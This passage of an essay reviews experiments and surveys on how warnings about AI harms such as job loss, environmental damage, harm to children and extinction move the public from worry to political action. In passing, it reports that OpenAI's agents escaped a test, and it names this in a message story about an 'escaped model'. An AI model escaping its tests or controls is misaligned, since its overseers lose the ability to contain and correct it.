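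Hoes and Gilardi found that people considered immediate harms from AI more likely than existential ones. Surprisingly, when asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, people gave similar ratings to existential risks, immediate risks and AI's benefits. Perhaps many of their ratings were near the top of the scale, or they had trouble taking the question literally. Either way, someone who rates the end of humanity as about as significant as a rise in misinformation probably hasn't imagined it in much detail.

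The newest message tests suggest that campaigners may not have to choose between warning about current harms and warning about catastrophe. Engagious found in focus groups that conservative and liberal men and women all responded well to a story that began with current problems, went on to OpenAI's escaped model and ended with catastrophe. Extinction did badly as a separate theme in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but people may find it easier to believe after hearing about something that really happened. The focus groups were not a randomised experiment, though, so they can't show that the order made the difference.

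### One victim or many?

A catastrophe that would kill billions is hard to picture, and people often respond more strongly to one named victim than to a large number. An Australian honours student and colleagues tested whether this applies to AI. They wrote two versions of a short story about each of four risks: facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One version followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to show the size of the problem. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern before and after.

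All the stories increased concern, and the researchers say that stories about one victim increased it more than statistical ones. They attribute the difference to vividness, but a caption under one of their own graphs says that readers found the stories about individuals less vivid.

The caption is probably wrong. In the statistical analysis, individual stories are coded 1 and statistical ones 2, and the coefficient is −0.06, which means less concern after the statistical stories. The rest of the analysis and earlier research on identifiable victims support the same conclusion. The caption uses different codes (0 and 1), which makes it easy to reverse a label. The data are public, so anyone can check.

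The effect is small, and vividness may not explain all of it. The researchers say that vividness "fully" accounts for the difference, but it accounts for only about two-thirds of the coefficient (0.04 of the 0.06). The rest was too small to distinguish from zero, though it may not be zero. People might also have called a story vivid because it worried them more.

A story about a danger can be compelling even if the danger has not happened yet, which may be the study's most useful result for campaigners who want to talk about extinction. The most compelling story in the study followed one victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and it was the only one that the researchers set in the future instead of taking from the news. But people already know what a poison gas attack is, and it is much harder to write a convincing story about one person killed by a superintelligence. The researchers also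 warn that stories can be too vivid, and mention the television series *Chernobyl*, which may have made people more afraid of nuclear power than they should be.

### What happens after people have read the warning?

None of the results above shows anyone making a demand of a company or a government. The Oxford student came closest, by asking people whether they intended to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. Readers of either the fear article or the hope article were somewhat more likely than the control group to say yes. Those who felt stronger fear or hope also reported stronger intentions. But the effects were small, nobody checked whether the conversations took place, and talking to a friend about AI is very different from writing to a senator.

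It is easy to raise support for regulation, but also easy to overstate the increase. Wilson, who argues that AI safety needs a mass movement, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes with material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. But they were judging how their own views had changed, immediately after reading something meant to change them, so they probably felt some pressure to report a change.

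Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes, including whether participants supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article gives results only for beliefs about AI's risks and benefits. The signatures would have been more interesting for our purposes than most of what they published. Their data are public, so another researcher could check.

Online experiments can measure actions. Hackenburg and colleagues counted real petition signatures and let people choose whether 25 pence went to the organisation behind the petition, to another charity or to neither. Nobody seems to have used this method to compare warnings of AI catastrophe.

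*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (2026) reports an experiment about a much milder risk than catastrophe. Researchers told some of their 993 respondents that unrestricted AI tools can erode quantitative skills in the long run. Before this, people in both groups thought the tools improved those skills. Afterwards, those who got the information thought on average that the tools did harm. They also became more supportive of restrictions on everyone, but they were willing to pay just as much for the tools as before.

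A parent could reasonably, and without hypocrisy, want a rule for all children and still buy the tools so that her own child isn't the only one without them. Many people may feel the same about AI in general. A researcher who measured only private behaviour would have concluded that the warning failed, and one who measured only opinions might have expected parents to stop buying.

We also know very little about how long these effects last. The Harvard audience answered the second survey before going home. The Existential Risk Observatory did not contact its participants again, and relied on earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. Some people may forget a warning within a week, while others may start to feel hopeless only after thinking about it for a month or reading ten more articles like it. A survey taken five minutes after the first article would miss this delayed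 hopelessness.

The most serious gap in the evidence is about despair, because that is what the two sides disagree about. The Harvard survey could not have detected despair, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded". Someone who answered 90% might still have been confident that governments would step in. The Oxford student came much closer to measuring despair by asking people how effective they thought regulation would be, but the published summary compares averages. If the fear article made 60 of its 300 readers keener on regulation and convinced another 20 that nothing could be done, average support would go up and the summary would not show that those 20 had given up.

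## When do predictions about AI make people withdraw?

The best direct evidence that predictions about AI can put people off politics comes from predictions about jobs rather than catastrophe. In two experiments, people who read that AI would replace human workers were less willing to get involved in the politics of AI than people who read that it would create jobs. Other experiments on jobs found no withdrawal, and in some, people wanted more from their governments.

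### Job losses and trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) first analyses a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, people tended to think that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average answer as 3.16 on a five-point scale and calls this "well above" the midpoint, but it is only slightly above. *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026) dates the survey to April and May 2021. ChatGPT came out a year and a half later, so few respondents can have been thinking of a system they had used.

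LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to replace workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. This engagement included joining discussions, civic participation and helping to design technology policy. Both links remained after the researchers controlled for people's politics, social background and attitudes to technology. Even so, people who already distrusted politicians may have been quicker to expect AI to replace workers.

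Granulo and colleagues ran preregistered experiments on nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US to test whether the belief itself has an effect. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces labour, and others about one in which it creates jobs. Those who read about AI replacing labour reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. The preprint of *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* reported the same pattern in a separate sample of 400 Americans.

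The size of the effect is less clear. ScienceBlog calls it "very large" in the UK but gives no figure and doesn't specify whether it means the effect on trust or on willingness to engage. The effect on willingness to engage matters much more here, and it could be far smaller.

The comparison also has no neutral group, because everyone read one prediction or the other. The prediction of job losses may have put people off politics, or the prediction of new jobs may have made them keener on it.

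### Despair, distrust or protest?

The experiments give the most direct evidence of distrust, because they measured it. Raff suggests that people who expect a technology as far-reaching as AI to replace human labour may lose confidence in the political system as a whole.

Protest is a weaker explanation, because people inclined to protest should have become more willing to act as their trust fell. Some respondents may still have been angry. A warehouse worker who would join a strike against automation might not want to discuss technology policy or help design it, so his answer to a general question about engagement could make him look withdrawn.

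People would despair only if they believed that nothing they or their institutions did could prevent the job losses. They may have believed this, but the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* states that the study did not examine the psychological mechanism. Another, more mundane explanation is that people may find it more appealing to get involved with a technology that creates jobs than with one that destroys them.

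ScienceBlog's hypothetical example of a reader who stops voting in local elections goes well beyond the evidence. The experiments measured how willing people said they were to engage with AI and did not track whether they voted.

Granulo recommends telling people that AI's effect on work is still open and that democratic choices can shape it. This is sensible advice, but the experiments instead tested the message that AI will create jobs, which doesn't tell people whether they have any influence over AI's effect on work.

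### Experiments that found no withdrawal

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 that included a neutral group. Three groups each read a statement by a different fictional politician, and a fourth read nothing. The pessimistic politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The third said the future was uncertain, and promised some worker protection and some promotion of AI. Participants could not continue until they correctly answered questions about what they had read.

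Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three Change.org petitions. The petitions matched the three statements, so one favoured AI.

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and had no detectable effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. These results don't fit the idea that predictions of job losses drive people out of politics, because the pessimistic statement should then have lowered willingness to sign the most. The optimistic statement mainly reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition, so it seems more likely to have reassured people than to have made them give up.

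Battiston and colleagues conclude in their subtitle that "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements, but not for the pessimistic one.

Two differences might explain why this experiment and the one by Granulo and colleagues got different results. First, the pessimistic politician offered to do something about the job losses, so readers got a remedy along with the bad news. Second, the question about signing concerned a particular petition that people could look at, and someone who dislikes the whole subject can still be willing to sign one. People asked a general question about engagement have to imagine what they would need to do.

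About 43% of the full sample said they would sign, but only around 3% did. That is about 7 signatures for every 100 people who said they would sign, compared with roughly 70 in the Dutch petition against cruise missiles. The link for signing appeared only on the survey's last screen, which may have reduced the number of signatures. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement affected how many people signed.

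The statements had no lasting effect on opinion either. When 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. One speech about AI probably doesn't turn people into campaigners or make them give up permanently.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a test of whether a disaster that is almost here is more likely to cause despair than a distant one. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of their 2,440 American participants that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026. Others read the same forecast with a date of 2030 or 2060, and a control group got no date.

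The nearer dates did not alarm people more. Together, the three forecasts modestly raised worry about unemployment, but only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast was more believable. But all three may have had about the same small effect, with only one reaching significance by chance, since the groups given near and distant dates did not differ reliably. Support for retraining, a basic income and other policies hardly changed.

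These people had not given up. Most seem not to have believed the forecast, or not to have applied it to themselves. The AI systems that participants had seen in 2024 were much weaker than today's, so a two-year forecast might frighten people more now.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine*, let people see what AI could do instead of telling them. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though many rarely or never used them. Each participant improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged two opposing arguments and answered questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged about half of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

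Using ChatGPT did not make people think they were more likely to lose their jobs. They became more positive about AI, and were 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. But they also became more supportive of social policy, most clearly of the government ensuring training for everyone who wants it. Haslberger and colleagues think people who expected to benefit from AI became concerned about others who would not.

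The increase in support for training came entirely from men, which makes the result weaker than it first appears. Men also became more supportive of unemployment benefits, while women became less supportive. Even so, the experiment shows that people can make demands of the state without being afraid for their own jobs. Those demands may not be the ones AI campaigners want, since the same participants cared more about training workers and less about restraining AI.

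People who already expect AI to replace workers still have political opinions. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought that AI would replace workers' skills, reduce jobs and wages, and benefit only firms. They tended to favour taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration, the latter perhaps because they expected more competition for fewer jobs. These opinions are compatible with the European survey, because people can support a tax on AI without intending to do anything to get it passed.

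### Private coping

Many people try to protect themselves from job loss by learning to use AI tools, changing career or looking for work that seems safer. They can put a great deal of effort into this private coping without making any political demand. The focus group participants who told Trippenbach and colleagues that retraining was up to them were coping in this way.

*Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem* (2025) follows Jay, a student who wanted to write for a nonprofit organisation. At first he refused to accept that technology would replace him. By his fourth interview he was nervous about becoming a copywriter and expected that he would have to use AI if an employer required it. He still objected to businesses using AI for creative work when they could afford to pay a person. He had lost confidence that he could influence a future employer, but he still had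 plans for his own writing. Jay is only one student, but his case shows how someone who thinks companies should pay writers can end up treating the problem as a private career decision.

People who work for themselves can lose business by refusing to use AI. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers, mostly students, who did work such as design, software and marketing through sites like Upwork and Fiverr. The study describes an "adoption bind". A designer who refuses to use AI may lose clients to designers who work faster with it, but if she uses it, she helps normalize a tool that could replace her. She also has no employer to bargain with, and her clients may live in countries where she can't vote.

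*Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) studied people interviewed for jobs by AI systems. Applicants often accepted these interviews out of resignation rather than trust, because they had no better alternative. They had given up on changing the process but were still trying to get the job, and several described ways of tricking or bypassing the system because they found it rigid and unfair.

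People who cope privately, unlike those who are resigned, believe that something they can do will help. But private coping may do as little for regulation as resignation does, and it may take up evenings they could have spent at union meetings.

However, training could become a political issue. Jay and the freelancers had to adapt by themselves, but the people who used ChatGPT in the British experiment became more likely to say the government should provide training. The same fear can lead a worker who thinks she needs new skills to pay for a course herself or to demand that somebody else pay for it, though only the demand is activation.

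People can also be politically active on AI without demanding action. In the second survey by Battiston and colleagues, about half the respondents said they had become politically active on automation and AI or would do so, but mostly they meant talking to family, friends and colleagues.

### Digital resignation

Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, use "digital resignation" to describe what happens when people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to consumer surveillance, and argue that routine corporate practices encourage this feeling of helplessness.

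Suppose a woman wants a parking app but doesn't want it to share her location. She opens the privacy policy, finds thirty pages of legal language, and learns that she must accept all of it or park somewhere else, so she accepts. After this happens with a hundred apps, she stops opening the policies. A researcher who looked only at what she clicked might conclude that she didn't care about privacy.

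Draper and Turow's theory is close to the original account of learned helplessness. In their account, a company could discourage its customers without intending to, just by doing what its lawyers and designers find convenient. However, they offer a framework rather than an experiment, and it is easier to show that people feel helpless about privacy than to show that company practices caused the feeling. People might also have learned it from governments that did not enforce privacy laws.

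The job applicants are a good example of digital resignation applied to AI. They wanted something different, but the employer gave them no other way to apply. National AI policy is a harder case, because few people have tried to influence it and failed. If companies encourage resignation about policy, they probably do it through what they say about the future.

### Does calling AI inevitable make people give up?

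Some industry witnesses told US senators that AI was inevitable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes one of them, William Dally of NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI: "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Dally pointed out that AI algorithms are widely available and that anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button.

This is a good argument against recalling software that is already public, but a much weaker one against limiting the next generation of systems, which companies still have to train in large data centres full of chips like NVIDIA's. Someone who hears only the line about the genie could easily miss the difference.

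The analysis of the hearings also argues that a belief in inevitability makes legislators' work easier. That makes sense, since nobody can blame a senator for failing to stop something inevitable. But transcripts can't show whether talk of inevitability led Senator Blumenthal to doubt that a pause would happen. He may have reached that conclusion by counting the likely votes, without any influence from industry.

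A proper test would randomly assign people to be told either that nobody can stop AI or that its course is still undecided, then compare how many in each group contacted a legislator. None of the experiments on jobs did this. Menon and Zhang came fairly close by giving people a date on which AI would arrive, and support for policy hardly changed. But a predicted date doesn't imply that nobody can stop AI, and their study measured opinions rather than action.

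FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) recommends telling people clearly that AI is different from human thinking, because this "reduces fatalism and fear". The institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tested short messages on 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, and compared their responses with those of people who read no message. According to its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the outcomes included collective efficacy, which makes the research more relevant to this question than most.

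All the messages were about AI and its bias, though, so the advice may not help someone who is afraid of losing her job or of machines escaping human control. Another problem is that FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data to make predictions or support decisions, which may sound harmless. If people become less fatalistic for that reason, they have lost their fear of the threat without gaining confidence that they could stop it, and they might give up very quickly when they meet a more capable system.

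Talk of inevitability could also backfire on the companies. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm described "reactance", the urge people feel to resist when someone seems to be taking away their freedom to choose. Futures Garden's *Reactance and future narratives* applies this to predictions, arguing that people push back harder the more loudly someone insists a future is inevitable.

Reactance and resignation may affect different people, or the same person on different subjects. People can only defend a freedom they think they have. An office worker who has always chosen her own software may be furious to hear that she will have to use AI. Yet she may feel nothing when she hears that governments can't control it, because she never thought she had any say in that. Her anger might lead only to private coping, such as refusing to use a chatbot at home.

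People who oppose AI sometimes accept that it looks unstoppable. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025) calls AI "seemingly inevitable" but open to challenge in ways that nobody yet properly understands. At least one challenge has clearly succeeded. According to Transforming Society, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a commitment from the studios not to replace script writing with AI. The strike affected how one industry could use AI, though it did not slow the technology's development.

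### What if resigned people are right?

If resignation is a rational response to privacy policies, it may also be rational for AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted the public about AI and argues that policymakers are not really listening. It also cites a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. People who distrust the companies and have seen a government ignore thousands of public comments have good reason not to submit another.

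Money may make governments even less responsive. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that the concentration of capital in AI has given the technology sector a greater interest in "regulatory capture", where an industry gains control of the bodies meant to regulate it. If the sector already has that control, people who ignore a campaign because they expect their letters to change nothing are more accurate than the campaigner who promises that letters will make a difference.

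People seem to take the performance of institutions into account. In the German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed, being interested in AI and looking for information made people more aware of the European Union's rules but did not directly lead them to support the rules. Their view of how well institutions were performing did affect their support. This suggests that teaching resigned people more about AI won't help much if their doubts are about the government.

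However, an ignored consultation shows only that consultations don't work. The Hollywood writers stopped writing the scripts that studios needed, rather than just submitting comments. Few members of the public have such leverage over an AI company, although voters have some over a legislator worried about re-election.

A belief that nothing will change can also come true only because so many people hold it. Suppose a legislature would pass a testing law if a million people demanded it, and three million would join the campaign if they expected it to succeed. Each of them expects only a few thousand others to take part, so almost none of them join and the law fails. If they had expected the campaign to succeed, they would have joined and the law would have passed.

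Other reasons for pessimism don't depend on what the public believes. If tests can't detect a dangerous model, or a developer abroad can ignore the law, letters from the public won't fix either problem. People who are resigned for these reasons would need a better law before they acted, while those who only doubt that others will join in might act once they saw a large crowd.

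## Which AI harms move people from worry to action?

A British study and an American study have each ranked AI harms by how much they make people want to act. Human extinction came last in both. Environmental damage came first in the British study and job loss in the American one.

### The British trial

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered, randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026. In it, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then reported how willing they were to act. The essay reports index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job loss, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The essay seems to have misreported the trend in concern about losing control of AI, so its figures for the trial also need some caution.

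The top score on the index is exactly 100, so the lab probably expressed each harm as a share of the strongest one. Extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Suppose zero stands for people who read no warning. If reading about environmental harm made 20 more people in every hundred willing to act, reading about extinction would have moved about 3. If the environmental text moved only 5, the extinction text would have moved fewer than one. A campaigner who chose extinction over environmental harm would lose 17 people in the first case and about 4 in the second. The essay gives no raw figures that would show which case is closer to the truth.

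The order of the harms in the middle is also uncertain. In Nadel's proposal on the funding site Manifund, the lab planned to divide people into eight groups. If the trial kept to that number, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of each group signing the petition, a gap of up to 6 percentage points between two groups could be due to chance.

The trial is more useful than a survey of intentions because it included a real petition, but the signing rate of more than a quarter is for all participants combined. It doesn't show which harm led the most people to sign, or how many would have signed without reading anything. When Battiston and colleagues put their petition link on the last screen of a survey, only about 3% signed. The lab's rate is so much higher that the way it presented the petition probably mattered a great deal.

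Environmental harm may have come first because Britain already has a large environmental movement. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their chatbots increased petition signing mainly among people who already backed the cause. Someone who has signed petitions about rivers for years needs little persuading to sign one about a technology that uses a lot of water. If so, the trial partly measured how many people already cared about the environment. These people signed a petition for AI regulation, but some might lose interest if the companies switched to clean power and recycled their water.

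### How the American test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions on 20 and 21 October 2025. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the strongest and the weakest, a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

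In an example with invented numbers, 100 people see the same four messages once. A message's simplest score is the number of people who picked it as strongest minus the number who picked it as weakest.

| Message | Picked as strongest | Picked as weakest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Inequality | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 |

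MaxDiff has an advantage over rating scales because it makes people choose between messages. On a rating scale, people can give every message top marks, much as Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the end of humanity and a rise in misinformation as about equally significant. The test was also large enough to be fairly precise. Each person saw each message about three times, so each message was seen roughly 3,500 times in total.

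But the scores always add up to zero, so some message has to do badly. Suppose all 100 people in the example would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages, or that none of them would. Either way, they could make the same choices and produce the same table. MaxDiff can therefore show that a message about jobs beats one about extinction without showing that either would get anybody to act.

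Trippenbach and colleagues describe the choice both as which message would make people most likely to act and as which they found most compelling. These can differ, because a person may find a message about job losses very convincing and still not know what to ask a legislator for. Even when the question is about action, people have to predict their own behaviour, and the participants in Shreedhar's climate research predicted theirs badly. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that MaxDiff resembles real decisions because people have to set priorities. However, people asked to sign a petition in the street are usually shown only one and decide whether to sign it.

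Average scores can also make it harder to spot the people most useful to a movement. If 30 people pick a message as strongest and 30 pick it as weakest, it scores zero, the same as a message nobody picks as either. An organiser looking for marchers would prefer the first message. In the invented table, the ten people who picked extinction might be the only ones willing to give their time to the cause. Only 4% of the Dutch sample marched against cruise missiles, so a message most people dislike could still recruit enough people for a large demonstration.

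### What Americans picked

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. The messages about children were also the most consistent, so it mattered less which of the three messages people saw. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among the oldest respondents and Trump voters. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the weakest, and extinction had the lowest score.

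Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the result when it calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Young adults were somewhat more open to it, or at least disliked two other themes more.

A theme's score also depends on how well the researchers wrote its three messages. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It did so badly that the theme's average would have been about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than the style of the message. That is reassuring, but three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction.

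Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people engage most with dangers they can connect with their own lives, but people may have picked the winning messages for a different reason. Messages about children came second even among people without children, and did especially well among people over 65, whose own children had grown up. Both groups seem to have been worried about someone else. This explanation better fits the British trial, where, according to the essay, people were moved to act by concern for others, anger and a harm that was happening now.

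### Why do the studies disagree about jobs?

The American and British studies disagree less than their rankings suggest. Jobs came first in America and second in Britain, where they scored 58, but the American test had no messages about the environment. If it had included some, jobs might have come second there too. The British trial did not test harm to children as a separate theme. Only jobs and extinction clearly appear in both sets of results, and jobs beat extinction both times.

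Americans and Britons could still differ. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that inflation and the cost of living made job loss feel more immediate to Americans. An American who loses a job may also lose health insurance, while a British worker can still use the National Health Service.

The difference in what the studies measured is probably more important. A worried employee can easily pick the message about jobs as the strongest of four because it describes her situation. When asked what she is willing to do, she may think of retraining, as people in the American focus groups did. Answers like hers would put jobs at the top of a MaxDiff ranking but lower in a ranking of willingness to act. If this is right, talking about jobs is a good way to get people's attention, but campaigners would have to explain what the government could do.

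Comparing the two studies cannot settle any of this, because they differ in country, date, themes and outcome. Running the same trial in both countries would help, and Nadel's proposal included an American experiment.

### Worry is a poor guide to action

A third study measured only worry. *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, also from October 2025. Participants rated 16 possible problems from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation worried them most, followed by scams and manipulation, then the use of AI for authoritarian control, then job loss. The suffering of AI systems came last and was the only problem with an average rating below 2.

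The table sets the three studies side by side.

| Harm | Willingness to act, Britain | Strongest message, United States | Worry, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Job loss | 58 | 1st of 6 | 4th of 16 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 | Not tested separately | Between 5th and 15th |
| Harm to children | Not tested separately | 2nd of 6 | Not tested |
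| Extinction | 14 | 6th of 6 | Not tested directly |

The survey left out data centres, the harm that did best in Britain, and harm to children, which came second in America. Anyone who chose a campaign theme from its results would not have considered either. The American test also had an omission, misinformation, which might be very effective at moving people to act or might worry them without suggesting anything to demand.

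Relationships are a better comparison. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues used, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, yet relationships scored 20 points below jobs on the British index. The essay argues that people act on harms that are specific, local and possible to fight, and that it is hard to know whom to petition about loneliness. It also suggests that messages about relationships would do much better if they focused on children, since 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. That is plausible given the American results, but the 69% figure also measures worry rather than action.

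The AI harm that people find most threatening isn't necessarily the one that most moves them to act. In Social Change Lab's trial, environmental harm made people most willing to act. Transformer reported that the same lab had found autonomous weapons the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) concluded that AI-enabled warfare was "therefore the most likely to prompt social movements and protest", but this doesn't follow from the finding about threat.

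Travis M. also found that people who worry about one AI harm tend to worry about others. Every pair of the 16 concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Political views, education and knowledge of AI were weak predictors of that level. This may help campaigners who want rules against catastrophe but campaign first on another harm, because someone worried about scams is probably also more worried than average about superintelligence.

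A parent who demands action on chatbots won't necessarily go on to demand action on other AI risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that such a campaign might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. Parents who won those limits could reasonably consider the problem solved.

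Participants were also more worried about society than about themselves. At the start of the survey, 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves than for society. A campaign that covers only AI's personal effects could therefore miss much of what worries people.

### Did anger make people act?

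According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. More frightened participants seem to have been neither more nor less willing to act. But fear might have motivated some people and discouraged others, so that the two effects cancelled out.

The trial can't show that anger caused the action, because the lab, like the Oxford student, could randomly assign only the texts, not the emotions. People who already disliked technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign.

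Fear may also have played a part that the analysis could not detect. A man who reads that a data centre may drain his town's water supply might be frightened at first, then become angry with the company and sign. If researchers put fear and anger into the same statistical model, it may show an effect only for anger, because fear adds nothing to the prediction once anger is accounted for. Yet the man would not have become angry without being frightened first. The essay doesn't report whether the lab analysed the emotions together or one at a time.

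Other research makes a link between anger and action more plausible but doesn't show that anger causes action. In the Australian survey by Stanley and colleagues, angrier people took more collective action on the climate and more anxious people took less. But among people who read the gloomy climate text in the 63-country study, those who felt more of any negative emotion, including fear, did more. To test whether anger causes action, researchers would have to keep the harm the same and vary only how angry the message makes people.

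### How strong is the case against extinction?

Two organisations used different methods in different countries, and both found that extinction came last. This is fairly good evidence that a short message about extinction is a poor way to recruit the general public, but there are several reasons not to draw broader conclusions from it.

Both studies came before the warnings of September 2026 and before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. By the same reasoning, people should find it easier to take loss of control seriously now that they can think of a real case. But opinion polls changed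 little after the September warnings, so extinction might still come last if somebody repeated the studies today.

Extinction is also harder than job loss to convey in a single short message. Most people already know what it is like to lose a job, so one sentence is enough to remind them. To believe that AI could kill everyone, a person has to accept that machines will become far more capable, that their makers could lose control of them and that nobody would stop them in time. The Harvard audience heard those arguments for an hour, and more of them raised their estimates of the risk than lowered them, but most people won't listen for that long.

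The researchers' employers also had a stake in the results. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* describes the American paper as joint work with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, a campaign agency. The paper first argues from psychology that extinction messages fail, then presents the test as validating that argument. The same people wrote the messages, so they could have unintentionally made the extinction ones weaker. Social Change Lab had its own views. Its 2025 article for Waging Nonviolence called for people who could "tell us about AI threats in human terms", and its funding proposal promised advice to AI safety campaigners.

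This is a reason to treat the results with caution, but not to dismiss them. Trippenbach and colleagues take catastrophic risk seriously and came to the subject because of warnings about it, so they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail. The lab also registered its plans in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

Neither study shows why extinction did badly. People may have pushed the thought of death away, as Trippenbach and colleagues believe, or felt that nothing could be done. They may also not have believed that extinction was likely. One reader who commented on the essay thought that the arguments for extinction were wrong and that a movement devoted to them would help AI companies with their "marketing hype". The same reader was seriously concerned about smaller harms and would have joined a movement against those. That reader would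 help to put extinction last in a ranking of harms, but not out of resignation.

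## Do people act more when shown who is responsible and what could be done?

The British and American tests compared one AI harm with another. A campaigner could instead keep the harm the same and vary who gets the blame and what people should demand of them.

Appraisal theory, which explains people's emotions by how they interpret an event, predicts that this would matter. It explains why the bookkeeper in the earlier example is afraid when circumstances seem to decide her future, and angry when she can blame her finance director. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, point out that anger combines two separate judgements, that something is unfair and that somebody else is to blame. A farmer who loses his crop to hail may make the first judgement but has nobody to blame.

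Many warnings about AI catastrophe include neither a harm that people have already suffered nor anyone responsible for it. "AI could escape human control", for example, leaves out who is letting that happen. A campaigner could supply both by arguing that AI companies are already wronging the public by risking everyone's lives without asking. This is still a warning about extinction, but it gives listeners someone to be angry with.

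However, in the terrorism experiment described earlier, anger lowered people's estimates of the risk. A message that turns fear into anger could therefore make people more willing to act on a danger but also lead them to think it is smaller than they had believed.

### What a mobilising message contains

Sociologists reached similar conclusions by studying protest. For *Talking Politics* (1992), William Gamson listened to small groups of working people discussing political issues. He argued that people who act together share a sense of injustice, agency and identity. They are indignant about a harm somebody is causing, believe they can change it, and think of themselves as a "we" with an opponent.

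David Snow and Robert Benford wrote in 1988 that an organiser has to offer a diagnosis of what is wrong and who caused it, a remedy, and a reason to act. A campaigner against companion chatbots might write a letter that offers them in that order: "This company released its chatbot to children without testing it. The state should ban untested chatbots for under-16s. The committee votes on Thursday, so ring your representative before then." If the letter goes to members of a parents' association, its readers already share an identity.

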